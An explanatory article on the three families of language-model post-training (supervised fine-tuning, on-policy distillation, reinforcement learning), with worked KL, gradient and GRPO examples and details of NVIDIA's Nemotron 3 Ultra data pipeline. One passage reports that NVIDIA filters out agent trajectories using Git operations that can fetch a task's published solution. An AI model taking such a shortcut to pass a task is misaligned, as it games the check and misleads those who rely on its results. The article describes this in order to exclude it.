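# Supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning: the three families of language-model post-training and how they are combined

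## The three families and the terms used to describe them

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Pre-training gives the model a general command of language and most of its knowledge, while post-training is meant to teach it particular behaviour or skills, such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems or carrying out a task with software tools.

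Developers mostly post-train language models in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates finished texts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. On-policy distillation (OPD) also starts from the model's own attempts, but a second model supplies a target for every token. One model can go through all three. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model built to run on personal devices, describes SFT, then OPD, then RL.

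### What a language model computes, and what pre-training leaves undone

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model puts 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the next distribution is sharper, with 0.77 on "the". The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole response comes from the same multiplication, carried on to the last token:

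$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt (the text the user supplies), y is the response, y_t is its t-th token, and y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it. Post-training changes the factors on the right-hand side.

A freshly pre-trained model is good at predicting how documents continue, but that doesn't mean it will do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin show the gap with outputs from early work on OpenAI's GPT models that are plausible as continuations of the prompt but useless as answers. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another such request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced an English sentence about the dog crossing the road.

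Pre-trained models need more than better instruction-following. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that pre-training data seldom contain the task-specific patterns or the feedback that accurate reasoning and complex interaction require. Models may also lack specialist knowledge. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, places a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training to add this knowledge. The article's examples include code, medical databases and a company's internal documents.

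### Policies, prefixes and rollouts

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token.

The prefix is all the text before the next token, including the prompt. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) calls it the state, as do some other papers, and argues that a token's value depends on its prefix. For example, the token "21" is correct after "7 × 3 =" but wrong after "5 + 2 × 3 =", so raising its probability is useful only after the first. Training also changes which prefixes the model later produces, because new token probabilities lead it to write different text.

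A trajectory is a complete response from any source, including any reasoning and tool calls. A rollout is a trajectory generated by the model being trained or a recent copy of it. In distillation, the model being trained is the student, and the model whose outputs or probabilities supervise it is the teacher. The teacher is often larger than the student, but it can also be a model specialized in one subject or a version of the student with extra information in its prompt.

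On-policy training uses the model's own rollouts, and off-policy training uses trajectories from any other source. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) counts only the current student's trajectories as on-policy. Large training systems often depart slightly from this definition because they generate text and update the model at the same time, so a rollout can be several updates old by the time the model trains on it. Having a teacher rescore an old rollout gives fresh supervision, but on prefixes that the current student may no longer generate.

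Off-policy training also differs from offline training, though the two often go together. Offline training uses a fixed dataset. If a teacher writes new responses every day for a student to imitate, the student's training is off-policy but not offline.

### Who writes, what judges, and how often

The three families differ in who or what generates the trajectory, what evaluates it and how frequent the feedback is. Suppose a student model is given the prompt "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" and tends to add first, writing "5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21".

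In SFT, the model learns from responses written by a person or a stronger model. If the response to "5 + 2 × 3" is "2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11", training raises the probability of each of its tokens, given the ones before it. Developers judge responses when they choose what to include in the dataset, and training then treats every token as correct. This makes the signal dense, with one target per token. But the data doesn't include the model's own mistakes, so the model isn't trained on how to continue after wrongly writing "5 + 2 = 7", and such errors can compound in long responses.

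In RL the student writes and a grader scores the result. For arithmetic the grader can be a few lines of code that compare 21 with 11 and return 0. For other tasks it may be a person, or a model that predicts which answers people prefer. The usual score is an outcome reward, one number for the whole trajectory, which researchers call a sparse signal. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common set-up in which every token of the rollout shares that one outcome. The 0 is feedback on the student's own mistake, but, as Thinking Machines observes of a similar sum, it doesn't show whether the student got the order of operations wrong or slipped in the arithmetic.

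OPD starts from the same flawed attempt, and the developer runs a teacher over it. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to the token the student chose, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A competent teacher gives the opening "5 +" a low probability, so training can correct the step where the error began.

Thinking Machines compares these methods to ways of learning chess. Imitating a teacher's trajectories is like watching a grandmaster play. RL is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. OPD is like having a teacher grade each of your own moves from "blunder" to "brilliant".

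| Family | Who writes the trajectory | What judges it | How often | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Another source (off-policy) | The fixed text, whose every token is a target | Every token (dense) | Finished trajectories |
| RL | The model in training (on-policy) | A grader that gives a reward | Usually once per trajectory (sparse) | Prompts and a grader |
| OPD | The student (on-policy) | A teacher's probabilities | Every token (dense) | Prompts and a teacher with readable probabilities |

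Thinking Machines introduced the practice of classifying post-training methods by whether they are on-policy or off-policy and whether their feedback is dense or sparse. By 2026 this had become a standard way to introduce the subject. Acikgoz and colleagues use the same two axes, and so does *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, which adds that on-policy distillation (OPD) has the advantages of both on-policy training and dense feedback but requires a larger teacher.

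The RL row includes the word "usually" because some graders score every step of a chain of reasoning, which makes the signal much denser. Methods that use such graders are still RL rather than distillation, because they learn from a reward and not from another model's next-token probabilities, as OPD does. The two axes also allow a fourth combination, off-policy and sparse, which describes methods that learn from stored pairs of better and worse responses. These methods do not fit neatly into any of the three families.

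Some researchers count two families. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort methods first by where the trajectories come from, which yields an off-policy group and an on-policy group. They treat distillation as a way of constructing targets that can operate in either group. Nie likewise puts OPD closer to RL than to imitation of a teacher's texts, even where its loss function looks like a supervised one. This grouping is right about where the prefixes come from, and it explains why OPD and RL can share so much machinery. It is less useful to a developer choosing between them, because RL requires a grader that can tell good answers from bad, while OPD requires a suitable teacher, and the developer may have only one of these.

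Not every model can serve as the teacher in OPD. A developer can run SFT with only the text a model produces, but OPD needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student wrote. The usual form of OPD also requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way. If one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and the other as two, their probabilities do not line up position by position. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, lists this requirement among the details that decide whether OPD works.

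### Forward and reverse KL

Distillation needs a measure of how far the student's next-token probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is not symmetric, so it comes in two directions. Write p(v) for the probability that the student gives to token v after some prefix, and q(v) for the teacher's:

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

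Each formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities over the vocabulary. Reverse KL weights the average by the student's probabilities, and forward KL weights it by the teacher's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, although single tokens can contribute negative amounts.

Suppose the student's response to the earlier sum can start with only three tokens: "5" (the student is about to add first), "First" (which leaves either order open) and "2" (the student is about to multiply first, which is correct).

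| Token | Student p | Teacher q | Share of reverse KL | Share of forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.50 | 0.05 | +1.151 | −0.115 |
| "First" | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.046 | +0.054 |
| "2" | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.220 | +0.659 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.885 | 0.598 |

Nearly all of the reverse KL penalty comes from "5", which has a probability of one half under the student and almost zero under the teacher. Nearly all of the forward KL penalty comes from "2", which is the most likely choice under the teacher but has a low probability under the student.

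Changing one probability at a time shows how forward and reverse KL differ. If the teacher's probability for "5" falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, with the lost probability moving to "First", reverse KL rises from 0.885 to about 3.15, while forward KL rises only from 0.598 to 0.77. If the teacher's original probabilities are restored and the student's probability for "2" falls from 0.2 to 0.002, with the lost probability again moving to "First", forward KL rises to about 3.18 and reverse KL only to 1.32.

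The two divergences behave differently because they weight the logarithms differently. If the teacher's probability q(v) for a token approaches zero while the student's probability p(v) does not, the ratio p/q grows without limit. Reverse KL weights the logarithm of this ratio by p(v), so it heavily penalises the student for producing tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. If p(v) approaches zero while q(v) does not, the ratio q/p grows without limit, and forward KL weights its logarithm by q(v), so it heavily penalises the student for omitting the token. Reverse KL gives this omission almost no direct weight because p(v) is close to zero, so the omission affects it only through the tokens that receive the probability instead.

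Forward and reverse KL favour different compromises when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with more than one peak. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve to put some probability wherever the target has some, so researchers call it mode-covering. Minimising reverse KL concentrates the curve on one peak, so they call it mode-seeking.

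The two measures differ little when the student is close to the teacher. If the student's probabilities are 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, both measures come to about 0.001 nats against the original teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove more generally that the two directions push the student in almost the same way near the point where student and teacher agree. The choice between them matters when the models start far apart, or when the student is too small to reproduce the teacher.

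The direction of the KL divergence is a separate choice from whether training is on-policy or off-policy. The source of the trajectories determines which prefixes come up in training, and the KL direction determines how the student and teacher are compared at each prefix. In practice, on-policy training is often paired with reverse KL and off-policy training with forward KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) attributes part of this habit to sampling. If a developer estimates KL from single tokens, tokens drawn from the student naturally give an estimate of reverse KL, and tokens drawn from the teacher give an estimate of forward KL. With both models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the developer can use any combination.

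Zucchet and Linderman tested whether the separation has practical consequences by training a small Qwen3 model under all four combinations of KL direction and trajectory source. They tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities. Reverse KL lowered entropy and forward KL raised it, regardless of which model generated the trajectories. Changing the model that generated the trajectories had an effect a third to a half as large. The experiment used one small student and mathematics problems, but the pattern held for every teacher they tried.

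SFT trains on fixed text, which records which token came next but not the probabilities that its writer would have given to the others. Zucchet and Linderman describe this training as forward KL towards an implicit teacher, the unseen distribution from which the text is a sample. SFT cannot use reverse KL, because computing it would require the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student prefers but the text does not contain.

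## Supervised fine-tuning: imitating fixed trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same objective as pre-training, predicting the next token of an existing text, but it uses different data. A developer assembles prompts paired with the responses the model should give.

### The loss and its gradient

SFT raises the product of the token probabilities for each response in the dataset. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss, a number that training tries to lower:

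$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each term is the negative log-probability of one target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. A target token that the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 nats to the loss, one at 0.2 adds 1.6, and one at 0.001 adds 6.9. The prefix always comes from the dataset, so even if the model would have generated a different third token, the fourth term is conditioned on the dataset's third token.

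In the earlier example, the student opens its answer to "5 + 2 × 3" with "5" half the time, "First" 30% of the time and "2" 20% of the time. The dataset's response begins with "2", so "2" is the target. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per token. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the target. The derivatives here are 0.50 for "5", 0.30 for "First" and −0.80 for "2". An update moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises the logit of "2" by 0.80 times the step size and lowers the other two. If the student had already given "2" a probability of 0.95, the increase would have been only 0.05 times the step size. Thinking Machines likewise describes the student as moving towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the student was to write that token itself.

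Jiang and colleagues reach a related result by rewriting SFT as a special case of RL. In this version, the model samples a response and receives a reward only if the sample exactly matches the dataset's response. The reward is one divided by the probability the model gave to that response. Averaged over many samples, this produces the SFT gradient. SFT therefore implicitly gives a reward of 1,000 to a response that the model would write once in a thousand attempts.

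Large updates on unlikely tokens are useful when the tokens are unlikely because the student lacks a skill. But a wrong step in the data is also unlikely under a competent student, and it produces the same large update. The loss does not distinguish between the two cases, so much of the work in SFT goes into choosing the data.

### Forward KL to the writer of the data

Suppose that the writer of the dataset, whether a person or a model, chooses the next token after some prefix with probabilities q(v), and the student's probabilities are p(v). The average loss at that position splits into two parts:

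$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) \;=\; -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v) \;+\; \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The first term on the right is the writer's entropy, which the student can't change, and the second is the forward KL. Training can therefore lower the loss only by lowering the forward KL. With the earlier table's probabilities, the loss is 1.422 nats, of which 0.598 is the forward KL and 0.824 is the teacher's entropy, which would remain even if the student matched the teacher exactly.

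If several people or models wrote the data, q is a mixture of them, and the student learns to produce that mixture. The result concerns averages over many samples, but when training makes repeated passes over a small dataset, the student can lower its loss further by memorising the particular responses.

When a model writes the training text, the developer may be able to train on its probabilities instead of a sampled token. The derivative for each logit is then p(v) − q(v), which in this example is 0.45 for "5", −0.05 for "First" and −0.40 for "2". With sampled text, the target is "2" in 60% of draws, "First" in 35% and "5" in 5%, so one draw in twenty pushes the student towards "5", the opening it should abandon. The average push over many draws is the same because, as Thinking Machines points out, sampled sequences give an unbiased estimate of the same objective. Using full probabilities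 removes the noise from sampling the target, but it has the same requirements for the teacher as OPD, and providers of commercial models often sell only text.

### Which tokens count

Developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss. The model still receives the prompt as context, but a mask sets the loss on prompt tokens to zero, because the aim is to train the model to answer questions rather than write them.

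Masks can also exclude some of the assistant's own output from the loss. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 550 billion parameters, describes conversations in which some of the assistant's earlier replies are deliberately mediocre. Only the final reply is included in the loss, so the model practises giving a good answer after a poor start without learning to write the poor start. In other examples, NVIDIA cuts the reasoning off at random lengths but keeps the same final answer, so that the model can work within a limited reasoning budget. The mask covers the marker that closes the reasoning, because training on it would teach the model to stop thinking at arbitrary points.

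### Where the trajectories come from

Traditionally, an expert writes a good response to each prompt. The dataset can be small. Jiang and colleagues survey a 2023 experiment that used only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs and produced a model about as well aligned as much larger ones. Writing long chains of reasoning or hundreds of terminal commands by hand is much harder. In the application studies from 2023 to 2025 that Jiang and colleagues reviewed, researchers moved from labelling data through commercial services to generating it with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

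Other companies' models wrote most of the SFT responses that NVIDIA describes for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and software or additional models then selected among them.

| Data | Writer | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming: 1.2M Python reasoning traces, 1.0M in C++, 1.3M in Python with tool calls | GPT-OSS-120B | Rejection sampling: generate solutions and discard those that fail a check |
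| Code for graphics processors, about 100,000 samples | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | Candidates must compile and give correct numbers; for generated kernels, the fastest one stays |
| Multi-turn chat | GLM-5 | A reward model picks the best of several replies |
| Repairs to real software projects | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder | Rules about how the agent worked |

For terminal use, DeepSeek-V3.2 worked through software, data-processing and scientific tasks in a live terminal. This produced about 370,000 multi-turn conversations, which include attempts to recover from errors. But the errors are the teacher's, and a student may make different ones.

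The rules for software repairs filter out trajectories that may reach a working fix but do so in ways a model shouldn't imitate. NVIDIA drops trajectories that edit code but never run the tests, or that alternate endlessly between editing and testing. It also drops those in which the agent spends most of its turns reading files and rarely changes one, often makes malformed tool calls, or leaves debugging statements in the final patch. Another rule excludes certain operations in the version-control system Git, some of which can fetch the published solution. An outcome test would miss most of these faults, and SFT would then raise the probability of every command in the trajectory, including the bad ones.

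The two SFT stages can hold at most roughly 70 billion tokens, about a third of one percent of the 20 trillion used in pre-training.

When the filtered responses come from the student itself, the method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which lies on the border with RL.

### Copying style without accuracy

An early test of training on a stronger model's text had discouraging results overall, although human raters judged the outputs favorably. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison with ChatGPT's own answers, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal or better.

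However, the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 after training on the broad conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. More data of the same kind didn't improve the model's results on this benchmark or the others.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained one 81%, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One answer about an RL algorithm had ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

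Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to a gap in knowledge. ChatGPT had learned far more in pre-training, and a dataset perhaps a thousand times smaller could not make up the difference. The loss may also explain part of this, because the model learns style from every example, while a particular fact may appear only once.

Narrower imitation worked much better in the same experiments. Training on 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs made to resemble Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing more than half of the gap. The "false promise" finding therefore applies to broad imitation with thin coverage of each skill, not to SFT in general.

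Later work on reasoning, which trains students on a teacher's whole chain of reasoning and concentrates on a few domains, supports this. Thinking Machines trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on responses to 400,000 prompts, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. It also cites two older Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that reached 55.5% and 69.7% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. A student can't reach these scores by copying tone, because the answers have to be right. Base models had also improved since 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that better base models were the best route to better students. Training on more examples does improve results, but each further gain requires more of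 them.

### Do errors compound?

Because SFT data lacks the model's own mistakes, one early deviation from the kind of text the model trained on can lead to more. Suppose the chance of leaving the demonstrated path is 0.1% at each token. The chance of staying on it is then 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because it treats every deviation as independent and equally likely. Leaving the demonstrated path is also not always an error; for example, opening with "First" instead of "2" does no harm. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the independence assumption fails for language models in particular, because they can use the text they have already generated, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall as a text goes on. Drawing several answers and taking the most common one also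 helps more than it would if errors accumulated uniformly.

A model's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found when models had their own earlier errors in context. Prompting them to check their work did not fully fix this. Hiding older turns from Gemma3 12B let it keep going for longer, but this relied on the task not requiring those turns. Finished models have been through several kinds of training, so SFT may not be the only cause.

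The formal version of the worry comes from robotics and game playing. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of an imitator can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

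where J is the expected total cost, π the imitator, π* the expert, T the number of steps and ε the imitator's average error rate on situations that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The reasoning is short: there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability around ε, and after a mistake the imitator may pay the full cost at each of up to T remaining steps.

The bound assumes nothing about recovery, so it covers tasks in which one mistake ruins everything that follows. Ross and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of mistakes in one such task, a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction takes the previous one as input. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives 0.1. Total error would grow only in proportion to T if the expert could recover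 from any mistake within a few steps and the imitator had learned to act well in the situations its own actions create. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims to meet the second condition by having the expert label situations that the imitator reaches.

Foster, Block and Misra replied in 2024 that the quadratic growth is not inherent in imitation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate their result for language models. If one of the models that training could produce matches the writer of the data exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model with the lowest SFT loss satisfies

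$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of training trajectories, |Π| is the number of candidate models, and D_H is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart the student's and teacher's distributions over whole responses are. If each complete response is scored between 0 and 1, the student's average score is at most D_H below the teacher's. If the logarithm were 1,000, training on 200,000 trajectories would keep this shortfall within 0.1. Response length does not appear in the bound.

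Both results can be true because they treat the error rate per step differently. Ross and Bagnell hold it fixed as the task gets longer, as does the 37% calculation. But the SFT loss adds up the errors over an entire response, so a student that kept a 0.1% error rate at every length would have a steadily worse loss on longer responses, and a candidate with a lower error rate would achieve a lower loss. Longer trajectories also supply more target tokens. This argument assumes that the set of candidates doesn't grow with length, which is reasonable for a language model because the same parameters serve every position.

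The assumption that some candidate matches the writer exactly looks doubtful when a small student imitates a much larger teacher, one of the cases Rohatgi and colleagues have in mind. They show that the growth with length can then return. In their example, the best available student has a squared distance of at most ε² from the teacher, but the student with the lowest SFT loss can have a squared distance that grows like ε² times the length, until it reaches a constant ceiling.

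They also prove that no objective that sums per-token losses, including those of online imitation methods such as DAgger, can avoid this linear growth in the worst case. A different estimator can avoid it in principle but is impractical to compute. Only experiments can show how close real students come to the worst case, and the reasoning results above suggest that many stay far from it.

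## Reinforcement learning: scoring the model's own attempts

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require anyone to write a good response, but it does require a grader that can recognise one.

### The objective and its gradient

RL aims to make the average reward of the model's rollouts as high as possible. Most formulations subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before RL:

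$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a reverse KL over whole responses.

Leaving the penalty aside, the objective is a sum over every possible response, each weighted by its probability. Its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

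Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 responses of just ten tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a standard identity to get round the problem. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π equals π∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself samples:

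$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient, which a program can estimate by generating rollouts, scoring them and averaging. The part after the reward is the same gradient that SFT uses to raise the probability of a text. The reward only multiplies it, so the grader can be a person, a compiler or anything else that returns a number.

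Every token in a rollout gets the same multiplier, including correct steps in a failed attempt. Over many rollouts, though, the useful tokens still gain probability on average. The earlier student, for example, opens its answer to "5 + 2 × 3" with "5", "First" or "2". If these openings lead to the right answer 5%, 25% and 75% of the time, respectively, the student's overall success rate is 25%. The average push on each opening's logit is that opening's probability times the difference between its success rate and the overall rate.

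| Opening | Probability | Success rate after it | Average push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.50 | 5% | −0.10 |
| "First" | 0.30 | 25% | 0 |
| "2" | 0.20 | 75% | +0.10 |

Any single rollout can move the model in the wrong direction. If a student opens with "2" and then makes an arithmetic mistake, the good opening isn't reinforced. To reduce this noise, RL methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would normally earn on that prompt. The result is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. It multiplies every response's gradient by the same constant, and those terms average to zero because probabilities always sum to one. When rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline also makes failed attempts lower the probability of their tokens.

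### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the best possible policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out compactly, takes one line of algebra. Putting both terms of the objective under a single average gives

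$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the objective is highest when the KL is zero, which happens only when the model equals π*. Penalised RL therefore minimises reverse KL to a reweighted copy of the reference model, whereas SFT minimises forward KL to the writer of the data.

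Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With β at 0.5, the probability of each correct response relative to each wrong one rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the optimal success rate is 71%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the rate is 99.99%. In both cases, two responses with the same reward keep the same relative probability as in the reference model. A response that the reference model would never write still has zero probability, which is one reason researchers debate whether RL adds abilities.

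Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, a model could earn the maximum reward by writing the same highest-reward response every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation and code generation, and conclude that the penalty accounts for the method's success.

Later practice has weakened that conclusion. Lambert reports that many developers switch the penalty off when they train reasoning models, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes dropping it to encourage exploration. A program that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, which probably makes staying near the reference less important. Real training runs also stop well short of the optimum, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the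 algorithms in common use optimise approximations to the penalised objective. Whether the reward comes from people or programs, the formula describes the objective's optimum, not the model that a given run produces.

### One GRPO update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind many early systems trained on human feedback, gets its baseline from a value model. This is a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts at each token the reward still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to remove the extra network. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

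Suppose the model writes eight answers to one question and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If a wrong rollout opens with "5", which has probability 0.50, the advantage of −0.58 changes that token's logit by −0.29 times the step size. The logits of "First" and "2" rise by 0.17 and 0.12, in proportion to their current probabilities. The penalty raises the logit of "First" more than that of "2", although "2" is the better opening, because a wrong answer carries no information about what the model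 should have written instead. A correct rollout that opens with "2" raises that token's logit by 1.39 and lowers the other two.

The advantages depend on how many of the eight rollouts succeed.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | 0 in both cases |

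Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts agree. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division to avoid this bias. Lambert sees a drawback to removing it, because the model may learn most from a hard question that only one rollout answers correctly.

When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal about the task, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. This happens often on hard tasks, and also on easy ones. *Reasoning Curriculum* describes a common remedy, which is to keep only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. Before training a competitive-programming specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA removed every problem that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, which left about 3,500 problems.

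### Clipping the probability ratio

Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the text. GRPO, like PPO, corrects for this with the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model generated it:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

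The quantity to maximise, before any KL penalty, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where G is the number of rollouts in the group and |y_i| is the length of rollout i. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Say ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.20 when the model wrote it. If its rollout was correct, updates raise its probability until it passes 0.24, and then the gradient from that token becomes zero. If the rollout was wrong, updates lower the probability until it falls below 0.16. The limit applies only to movement in the intended direction. A token from a correct rollout that has drifted down to 0.10 still gets a full push upwards.

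The same ε restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.001 stops receiving updates at 0.0012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Lambert warns that clipping can therefore remove the gradient from rare but important tokens, such as those in a key reasoning step that the model seldom writes. Some newer methods loosen the upper limit. Another, called CISPO, caps the weight that the ratio gives to a token but always keeps the token's gradient.

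Dividing by the length of the rollout also has a side effect. Wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens carry the same total penalty, so each token of the longer one receives a tenth as much. This discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so several variants average over all tokens in the batch instead.

### What a large RL run consumes

*DeepSeekMath* describes an RL run from early 2024 that used about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 rollouts for each and at most 1,024 tokens per rollout. The run raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

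NVIDIA's main RL stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra covers mathematics, coding, terminal use, web search, chat, safety and other tasks in one run, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a batch size of 8,192. The batch size probably counts rollouts, because a smaller NVIDIA run pairs 128 prompts with a batch size of 2,048. Each batch would then hold 512 prompts. Rollouts can be up to 48,000 tokens long at first and 64,000 later, so a batch can contain almost 400 million tokens at first and more than 500 million later. Most rollouts end sooner, but if all of them reached the initial limit, about 180 batches would contain 70 billion tokens, the most that NVIDIA's two SFT stages together can hold.

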